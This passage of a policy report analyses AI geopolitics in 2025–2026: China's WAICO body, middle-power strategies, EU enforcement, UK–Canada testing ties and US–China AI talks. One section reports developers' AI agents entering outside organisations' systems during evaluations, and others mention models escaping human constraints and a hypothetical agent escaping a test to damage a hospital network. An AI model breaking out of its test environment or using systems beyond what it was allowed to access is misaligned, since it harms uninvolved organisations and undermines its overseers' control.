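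No member of the G7 or the European Union was on the July list. Distrust of a Chinese-led body seems a likelier reason than the European Union's binding AI rules, which Magliveras says mean it will never be interested. Those rules cannot be the whole explanation, since WAICO does not ask members to give up their own laws. The United States has made its distrust written policy. Basu finds that the diplomatic part of the American AI Action Plan amounts to countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

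### A seat and practical help

The case for WAICO starts with the fact that developing countries are excluded from decisions about AI made elsewhere. They had no vote when the G7 wrote its code of conduct, and they have none over American export rules. In the Council, Lesotho's vote will count as much as China's. At the launch, Guterres called WAICO a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

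China is also offering things these governments have asked for. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them equally among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year, enough to make a real difference to a small regulator. The actual number will be lower because, as Chatham House reports, the places will go through centres linked to ASEAN, the African Union and other groups, many of whose members have not joined WAICO. A country may therefore be able to get places without joining, so they are weak evidence for the value of membership.

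Open-weight models are the other part of the offer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 just before the launch, and Chatham House placed it among the top three models on one index at the time. A ministry can download it for free, but would need the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips to hold its 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. WAICO's promise to match needs with suppliers could help if members can share such machines.

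In Semafor's *Token diplomacy*, a Chinese AI researcher named Wang says it matters that the rest of the world has a choice. Washington's suspension of Fable 5 in June helps explain why this argument persuades ministers.

### Influence and standards

Basu sees WAICO as a new stage in an older strategy. Through its Digital Silk Road, China sold telephone networks and facial recognition systems across the developing world, which gave its companies influence over the standards for such equipment. China now wants to shape the rules as well. Basu expects it to use WAICO to build a common position among members and then take that position to the UN. He argues that the training and the diplomacy support each other, because Chinese technology spreads China's power while the shared principles make its state-centred approach look normal.

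Wong (2026) points out in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that standards also bring commercial advantages. If WAICO's members adopted a common format for documenting medical AI that Chinese companies already use at home, a Chinese firm could sell in all the member countries at once, while a Brazilian competitor would have to redo its paperwork.

Some Chinese writers have openly recommended seeking such influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to use low prices and open-source technology to gain commercial and political influence in third countries. Di is a scholar and does not speak for the government, so this shows that the idea is current in China, but not that it explains why China created WAICO.

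Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute goes further in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, comparing WAICO to the debts that some countries ran up under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The comparison exaggerates what the treaty does, since a member can leave on a year's notice. It is more convincing about the technology, because a government that has built its tax office, hospitals and schools around one supplier's systems cannot replace them in a year, whether the supplier is Chinese or American.

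Anyone who sees the organization as a bid for Chinese influence must also explain why so many governments would go along. Basu doubts that they will. Two months before the signing, he wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. The 38 signatures have made that statement out of date, but they do not refute his evidence for it. A decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyber issues won few full converts, and many developing countries used Chinese products while still seeing value in human rights safeguards. Governments could sign and keep the same attitude, because signing demands little of them and rules out nothing.

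Both readings can be true. Most aid programmes serve the donor, and Basu remarks that the United States shaped the rules of the early internet partly to benefit its own companies. For the members, it matters more whether WAICO leaves them better able to act without China.

### Conduct that would tell the readings apart

According to *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (李 and 谢, 2026), China said in an October 2026 progress report on its capacity-building work that access to technology was the starting point and independent development the goal. If that is the real goal, WAICO's engineers should teach people to compare, repair and replace models from any country. Courses that cover only Huawei's chips and Alibaba's models would suggest that China is training customers for its own companies.

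How WAICO runs its matching service will be just as revealing. If Senegal asks for software for its clinics, WAICO could invite offers from French, Indian, Senegalese and Chinese developers and publish the terms, or it could pass the request to a single Chinese supplier with a loan attached.

Who writes the first drafts of standards, and whether other members can change them, would help test Basu's reading. It would be supported if the Council adopted Chinese national standards with few amendments, and weakened if the Council took up international standards or a text from Brazil. UN votes are harder to interpret because many of these governments agreed with China on development before WAICO existed. A better sign of pressure would be a member changing its position soon after receiving help, or losing help after voting differently from China.

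Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. Restrictions would leave existing copies in place but make foreign users dependent on China for newer models. If China exempted WAICO's members from them, membership would become much more valuable and much harder to give up.

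## Middle powers and smaller coalitions, 2025–2026

Governments that trust neither Washington nor Beijing can look for partners among the middle powers. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the rules-based international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition". He called for middle powers to coordinate more closely, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said her country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. What such countries can achieve depends largely on how long they and the two leading powers, the United States and China, could manage without each other.

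### Four strategies

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House report by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), describes four strategies: specialise, align, share and hedge. It draws on national plans, workshops, and interviews with people building AI in middle powers. Varela Sandoval and colleagues think none of the strategies gives a country full control over its AI.

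A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain until others depend on it, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's lithography machines. This requires a large investment before anyone knows which product will be indispensable in the 2030s. The country can also lose what it has built to a foreign buyer. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. Chatham House advises governments to pick one or two areas and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers.

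A country aligns when it commits to one leading power in return for favourable access. The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States, using its money, energy and location to obtain data centres and advanced models. An aligned country gives up much of the rival's technology and may have to adopt its patron's standards. It has few alternatives if the patron's priorities change, so Chatham House recommends a written agreement that specifies when either side may suspend access. Such an agreement would have to bind the American government as well as the company, because a government order barring foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

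Countries can pool their money, rules and bargaining power. The European Union has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, research programmes and the AI Act. Pooling requires trust and discipline among members, who may disagree about who pays and who benefits. Smaller groups might find this easier. The Nordic countries, for example, could invest together in data centres that take advantage of their cool climates.

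Japan hedges by combining several suppliers. It uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, works with SoftBank on telecommunications, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging requires skilled staff who can make competing systems work together, and each supplier may distrust a customer that also buys from its rivals. A country can also become dependent on one company without noticing, as its data and workers' skills adapt to that company's products.

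Most middle powers mix these strategies. Japan, for example, hedges but also specialises in chip materials and has joined Pax Silica. Still, the strategies have different requirements, which limit who can use them. A small state with few engineers cannot hedge as Japan does, and without cheap energy or a strategic location it will not get the terms the Emirates got. Sharing with its neighbours may be its best option, if they are willing.

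### How much capacity is enough

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that middle powers seek enough capacity, choice and bargaining power that losing one foreign supplier would not force them to give way politically. This is a lower target than self-sufficiency. Much of it depends on portability, the ability to move data and software from one supplier to another. A railway could run its maintenance software on American chips and a Chinese open-weight model, provided it had spare chips, its own copy of the data and a second model its engineers had already tested.

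This target can't be measured with a single number, because a country could pass the test for its railways and fail it for its hospitals. A government would have to check each service separately and decide which interruptions it could tolerate. An electricity grid, for example, can't wait a month for a replacement the way a tourism office can.

Brookings advises middle powers against competing to build general-purpose AI models. Private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025, and five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Middle powers have a better chance in industrial AI, which runs robots, factories and infrastructure. Even there, China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about two million in operation. Middle powers would therefore do best selling to customers such as the operators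 of power grids, ports and hospitals, who may care more about the supplier's legal jurisdiction than the price.

Even this limited aim would be expensive. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. It hopes public purchasing will help close the gap. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and half of one per cent of that would be €10 billion. Companies can also borrow against firm government orders. If Europe, Japan and South Korea opened their tenders to one another, suppliers would have a larger market. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers, with exceptions for security.

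### Pooled computing and its results

The largest programmes are still mostly plans. Of the programmes in this table, only the two European ones pool resources across borders, but Brookings suggests building a wider coalition around the Japanese and South Korean projects.

| Programme | Resources | Results or timetable |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (large AI data centres) | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money for up to seven sites | Tender opened in July 2026, with the first sites due around mid-2028 |
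| Noetra, Japan | 44 investors and a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips | A general model planned for about 2028 and one for robots for about 2030 |
| Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, South Korea | Public support for competing groups of companies | Epoch AI listed four South Korean models from the first half of 2026 as notable |
| Gaia-X, Europe | Little capital and no single party responsible for a product | Standards and pilot projects, but no European rival to the big American cloud companies |

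The gigafactories will be small compared with the leading AI clusters. Their combined budget is €30 billion (about $35 billion), or $5 billion per site if there are seven. Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, had a hardware cost of $7 billion. If the leading cluster's hardware cost keeps doubling every year, it will reach about $56 billion in early 2028, more than the budget for all seven European sites. The gigafactories could still serve companies and universities that want to adapt models or run them under European law.

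South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable domestic models in 2025, which would be more than half of the 13 that the UN Scientific Panel found outside the United States and China. The South Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. South Korea is also backing its AI plans with a national growth fund of 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion), according to Tran (2026) in *Brokerage in the Black Box*.

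Noetra's strength is access to industrial data. Competing manufacturers can use federated training to build a shared model from their factories' data without the raw data leaving each site. But the planned cluster consists of American chips, so an American export ban could stop Noetra from expanding or replacing it.

Europe has succeeded at this kind of cooperation before. The aircraft maker Airbus was a company with its own finances, a product to deliver and customers with binding orders, none of which Gaia-X had. Brookings therefore wants a small group of governments and firms to start with one joint project, give access in proportion to contributions, and take big decisions by a large majority so that no member can block them alone. A smaller group would reach such a deal more easily but would have less money and a smaller market.

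### What middle powers can bargain with

Chip equipment is the middle powers' most powerful asset. Neither the United States nor China can quickly replace ASML's best machines, and American chip companies also need memory from South Korea and materials from Japan. The suppliers are less free to use this power than their market shares suggest, because American export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these products, because doing so could start the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

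A country that restricts exports of a product others depend on can lose that leverage. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recalls that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu recommends that countries instead combine different specialities, so that each depends on the others. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts of the optical components for advanced AI chips. Poorer countries can take part too. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the global chip assembly, packaging and testing market from 1% to 8% in ten years.

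Energy is easier to replace. A company that dislikes the terms in Abu Dhabi can build in Texas or Norway, although it will have fewer choices if electricity runs short as AI grows. The host country also has the most leverage before construction starts. Once it has paid for power lines and buildings, it depends on the foreign operator to install chips and keep replacing them.

Skilled staff give middle powers influence for as long as they stay. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and ten other countries now have similar organisations, often set up with British help. This testing gives developers a practical reason to work with the institute, but they can withdraw because it has no legal power to make them share models. Its skilled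 testers can also leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they test.

A coalition can jointly offer market access to companies that need foreign customers, or threaten to withhold it. Its members could also help fund safety, as in the worked example where outsiders help pay for a precaution.

Legitimacy is harder to measure. If the United States and China wrote safety rules alone, other countries could dismiss the rules as serving those two countries' interests. Support from India, Brazil and the African Union would weaken that objection. A leading power that wants others to follow its standards has reason to seek such support, but does not need anyone's approval to train a larger model in its own territory.

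### Beckley's case against middle-power influence

In "The Middle Power Delusion", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Tufts University political scientist Michael Beckley argues that middle powers overestimate their position. He says they attract more attention because they are more exposed, not because they are stronger. For years they could rely on American protection while trading with both sides in a growing world economy. During the Cold War some could also sell their loyalty, because each superpower wanted allies for its bloc.

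Beckley sees middle powers facing less demand for loyalty now. The United States and China compete within one world economy, and each wants to control systems that others depend on, such as finance, minerals and data. In passages that Drezner quotes in *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, Beckley concludes that middle powers cannot stand alone, form a third bloc or take refuge in temporary coalitions. He concludes that they must lean towards a larger system, though a few big ones, such as India, may keep more freedom.

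Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, replies from the viewpoint of the Gulf states. He agrees that the United States has unmatched strengths and that China will not replace it as the Gulf's protector. But he asks what a country should do when its patron becomes a danger to it. President Trump had publicly threatened to bomb Oman, a long-standing American ally. Marks expects Gulf states to respond by investing in ports, energy, AI infrastructure and arms industries, which would give them some hold over supply chains that both the United States and China need.

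His main evidence comes from mining. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel, which made foreign companies process it there, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo renegotiated its cobalt terms with China. These cases show that weaker countries can win better terms. They are weaker evidence of influence over AI, because a mining country usually wants investment and revenue, and a buyer can provide both without changing how anyone trains a model. Indonesia also relied heavily on Chinese companies to build its nickel industry, so it partly replaced one form of dependence with another.

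Drezner doubts that Washington is competing for partners. He describes the Trump administration as docile towards China and uninterested in much of Africa. On this view, an Asian ally might commit to the United States, only to find that Washington had made its own arrangement with China.

American policy on AI organisations gives Beckley more support. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft warned that participation in Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

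Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that not every country has to choose between them yet. This is weak evidence about the future because neither membership has required much so far. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

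### Guarantees or a coalition against superintelligence

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, wants middle powers to side with the United States and demand access to frontier models in return. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. The United States might then become so rich and powerful that it no longer needs allies. Until then, it needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China.

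In the first stage of the plan, middle powers would host data centres, invest in AI companies and use their models widely, so that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also prepare to supply China instead if Washington refused them access. Later they might demand the means to disable or destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. In the second stage, they would ask for superintelligence that refuses to help either leading power crush other countries.

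Forethought recognises that the guarantee in the last demand would bind the United States only if no future government could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one. Americans would have to hand political and military power permanently to an AI, and other countries would find this very hard to verify. Threatening to supply China could also backfire by closing the gap between the leaders and intensifying their race. Stronger middle powers might press for a slowdown, but a world with more independent powers could also have more wars and more racing.

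In 2025 Amadori and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, a coalition of middle powers that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They call siding with a superpower a "Vassal's Wager", because the ally has to hope that its patron will both control superintelligence and respect its independence afterwards. The coalition's agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

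Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop importing AI services from them. If a country pursued more dangerous research, all members would jointly increase the penalties, from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Amadori and colleagues hope that each superpower would eventually join to avoid isolation, especially if its rival had joined first.

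The population threshold would be harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce well over 20% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. To reach the population threshold, they would need India or several other large developing countries. Including them would make the coalition more representative, but they would want something in return for giving up cheap American and Chinese AI.

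The greatest difficulty is keeping the coalition together. The United States could threaten one country's chip supply while offering its neighbour an exemption. Penalties for leaving would help only if the remaining members were willing to impose them on an ally. Isolating both superpowers would also severely damage economies that trade heavily with them, and a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state would be hard to believe.

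The coalition would need rules for inspecting chips and data centres, which it could take from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI's plan would have the United States and China lead from the start. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services. Middle powers control much of the manufacturing, particularly if Taiwan takes part, but American companies design most of the chips and run most of the cloud services.

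Both plans rely on the same supply chain. Forethought would use it to bargain for access and political guarantees, which would do little for middle powers if superintelligence escapes everyone's control. Amadori and colleagues would use it to prevent that loss of control, but their plan requires many governments to accept large immediate losses. By early December 2026, there was no sign that any government had adopted either plan.

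### The European Union as a test of market power

The European Union is the clearest example of what a large market can achieve. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. That month, The Next Web reported that fines could reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

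The first serious test came when AI agents entered outside organisations' systems during evaluations by the agents' developers. OpenAI's agents had affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four incidents involving real systems outside the company. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The affected organisations had no say in the tests or safeguards, which the developers had chosen.

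The United States has the most direct authority over these developers because all four are American. The Commission's authority depends on their business in Europe. Kenya could investigate an intrusion under its own criminal law, but it would have little power over a foreign company that did not need the Kenyan market.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

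Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when it affected a real organisation, while a company could reply that it had intended only a simulation. Much may depend on whether the model was already on the market. If the exemption covers these accidents, Europe may be unable to act until some of the most dangerous testing is over.

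Enforcement can also harm Europe, because a ban on a model would deprive European businesses and hospitals of it, as the suspension of Fable 5 briefly did, whereas a fine falls on the developer. The Commission can threaten a ban more credibly if users have a good substitute. Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American companies, but it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

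So far, Europe's market has given it the standing to ask questions that most third countries could not. If the investigations led a developer to change how it contains its tests worldwide, that would be better evidence of market power. If the developer responded instead by delaying its European releases, no one elsewhere would be safer.

### British efforts to coordinate

Britain lacks a market of that size and is trying to build influence through cooperation on testing. On 13 October 2026 it renewed its AI security partnership with Canada (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The two governments will share information on frontier risks, work on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They had earlier agreed to share computing capacity, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy*.

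A minilateral coalition like this can start quickly because two similar institutes need only agree with each other. But when an American developer denies Britain access to a model, Canada also loses the test results Britain would have shared. The partnership will be more robust if each side contributes something the other lacks, such as access to a different developer or tests in different languages. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that the two countries also deploy AI together, because neither has enough scale alone.

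Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. A coalition of middle powers would not be enough to limit the most dangerous AI. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

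A less hopeful Chatham House study (2026) finds that the politics and economics of AI make global coordination nearly impossible for now. It advises states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might make coordination possible. In such a crisis, British and Canadian officials could act faster if they already trusted each other's tests, even without a prior agreement among larger powers.

### What policy texts can show

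Three groups of researchers have looked for evidence of cooperation in government documents. The Bennett School's *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) analysed 327 policy documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20. It found that countries take a practical approach, working on shared problems such as education and climate adaptation without choosing a technological bloc. It also found that many regions use training and peer support instead of penalties to get members to follow common standards.

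One of its main ideas is "functional equivalence", which means that different rules can achieve the same result. The Bennett School suggests, for instance, that ASEAN's voluntary standards and the European Union's binding law could be equivalent in reducing bias. To establish this, a researcher would have to look beyond the documents and compare, for example, how loan-assessment software at a bank in Jakarta and one in Madrid treats different groups of applicants.

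The choice of forums also complicates the claim that the study describes a "third path" beyond the United States and China. The Bennett School says the countries concerned represent 62% of the world's economic output. But the United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so texts from those forums may partly reflect their views.

Singh, Dua and Shehu (2026), in *International Affairs*, compared AI strategies from more than 70 countries and several international organisations. They used topic models, which are statistical methods for finding words that often occur together. For example, "patient", "hospital" and "diagnosis" might form one topic. The model estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic, and countries whose documents have a similar mix of topics form a cluster.

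In *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), Singh reports that European Union countries cluster around balancing competitiveness with ethics, and Latin American countries around building on their existing digital infrastructure. Spain appears in both clusters. The United States and China do not cluster with any other country, as each has its own strategy focused on dominance, research and scientific expertise. Singh sees these patterns as evidence that other countries learn from one another and that something like global cooperation already exists.

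The clusters are good evidence of shared priorities but weaker evidence of learning. Spain and Chile could write similar strategies because one copied the other, both read the same World Bank report, or they face similar problems. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need drafts, dates and interviews with officials. Even a copied passage may have no effect if the ministry lacks the money to carry it out.

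Tran studied South Korea, Singapore and India in depth as "technological swing states", meaning countries with technical strength and ties to both the United States and China. South Korea delayed to gain time. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and it obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different tasks and offers certification and audit rules that can work across borders. India influences how others define the problem, as when it used its 2023 G20 presidency to emphasise development and inclusion.

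Tran argues that such countries become more useful because outsiders cannot fully understand or inspect frontier models. If neither rival trusts the other's account of a model, both might accept an audit by a credible third party. This is plausible, but the United States and China did not accept such an audit in any of the three cases. Tran does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies, or that a central position always brings influence.

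The South Korean case comes closest to showing such influence in practice, because the waivers allowed factories to keep operating. But this influence can be fragile, since by mid-2025 the Trump administration was considering withdrawing the waivers.

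## Would the United States and China accept common limits? The debate of 2026

Middle powers can bargain over chips, markets and tests, but most frontier developers work under American or Chinese law, so only those two governments can limit them directly. In 2026 the United States and China resumed talks on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither promised to slow AI development, stop it at any level of capability or let the other inspect its data centres.

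### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the planned second round of talks never took place after President Trump returned to office. He and President Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

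The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This goal does not require them to restrain their competition. Bessent said the United States was able to talk because it was "in the lead", and that it would put American values into its models and spread them around the world.

Fudan University considers chip sales the clearest test of whether the two sides are sincere. Around the time of the summit, Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, for a total of up to 750,000. That is several times the known capacity of China's AI clusters in March 2025. But Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. In November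 Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders".

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session of the AI dialogue had taken place during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later Caixin still described the next round as due that month, and by early December there was no public sign that it had taken place.

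Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. China's official account mentions no such agreement, only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said both presidents agreed that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The scope of such a limit would depend on whether "major" covers, for example, a drone destroying a single radar station.

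On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two positions are consistent if he accepts rules he negotiates with Xi and rejects rules that other countries help to write. China, by contrast, wants a central role for the UN alongside the bilateral talks, as its foreign ministry repeated in September.

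The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the governments have not said who will staff it or what must happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, sets out a more detailed agenda. It proposes that the two sides first define a "major risk", then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have a say.

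Countries outside a bilateral US–China channel would also need warnings about AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and damaged a hospital network in Malaysia, China might warn the United States through that channel while nobody warned Malaysia.

### A narrow agenda or an ambitious one

Many American specialists want the dialogue to stay narrow. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a technical exchange on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, but not negotiations on an agreement. They would exclude export controls and open-source policy, on which the two governments are least likely to agree. They also want technical experts in both delegations because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled.

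Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considers a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable" but thinks the chances for narrow talks are better than in 2024. One reason is that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Safety researchers in the two countries therefore have findings to compare.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the September session to go further and discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the two governments could, as an intermediate step, discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would affect companies' conduct without requiring a common limit on how capable their models may become.

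Even a narrow agenda needs agencies that can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The United States has particular trouble maintaining continuity because each new administration replaces many senior officials.

Distrust also remains high. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Countries that host these data centres could lose customers. When asked the same day about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI, according to China News Service. In People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), Chinese experts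 accuse American politicians and companies of exaggerating a Chinese threat to justify containment. American officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale.

### What each government has promised at home

A government can promise another government only what it can make its own companies do. The American government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. President Trump's June order on access to frontier models expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Brookings notes. On 29 September he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to systems far beyond human ability.

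Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could eventually help an international agreement, since another government might trust their reports more than a company's own. But checking whether a company follows its procedures does not necessarily show whether its models are safe, and the accord sets no capability limits for auditors to enforce.

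China can compel its companies more easily. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

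The essay matters because Chinese officials can now raise loss of control without seeming to repeat a foreign worry. But it does not commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. A law requiring Chinese developers to delay a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions.

### The developers' proposals

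Some AI companies have asked for limits themselves. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing the development of frontier models. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

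Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and avoids arguments about which tests to use.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting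 ordinary text. Kaplan's criticism of the measure is convincing, but the same plan could use a group of varied tests instead, some of them secret.

A harder problem is that the companies behind these proposals are American, while the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind in cybersecurity. If only American laboratories stopped for a year, they could lose that lead, and open-weight models with comparable abilities would still appear. A short American pause could give them time to repair a particular safeguard, but a lasting limit would require Chinese developers to take part.

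Limits could also benefit the companies that propose them, because newcomers would have to meet expensive safety requirements before they had any revenue. Even if the proposals are sincere, this is a reason for governments to write the limits and for countries outside the race to have some say in the terms.

### Why a good deal can look like a loss

Two states may fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both, because each cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to state A and 15 to state B. If A subtracts *k* points for every point B gains beyond A's own gain, it values the deal at 10 − 5*k*. The deal is still worth 5 points to A when *k* is 1, but A refuses it when *k* exceeds 2, even though it would be 10 points better off in absolute terms.

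B could solve the problem by paying A 2.5, which would leave each with 12.5. Governments make such payments in trade deals, but they cannot easily compensate a rival for lost time or military advantage.

Both governments could see themselves as the losing side in an AI agreement. If neither may train models above a certain level, China can catch up to that level and the United States loses its lead. If both freeze their computing power instead, China accepts a lasting disadvantage. Trump expressed the American worry in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

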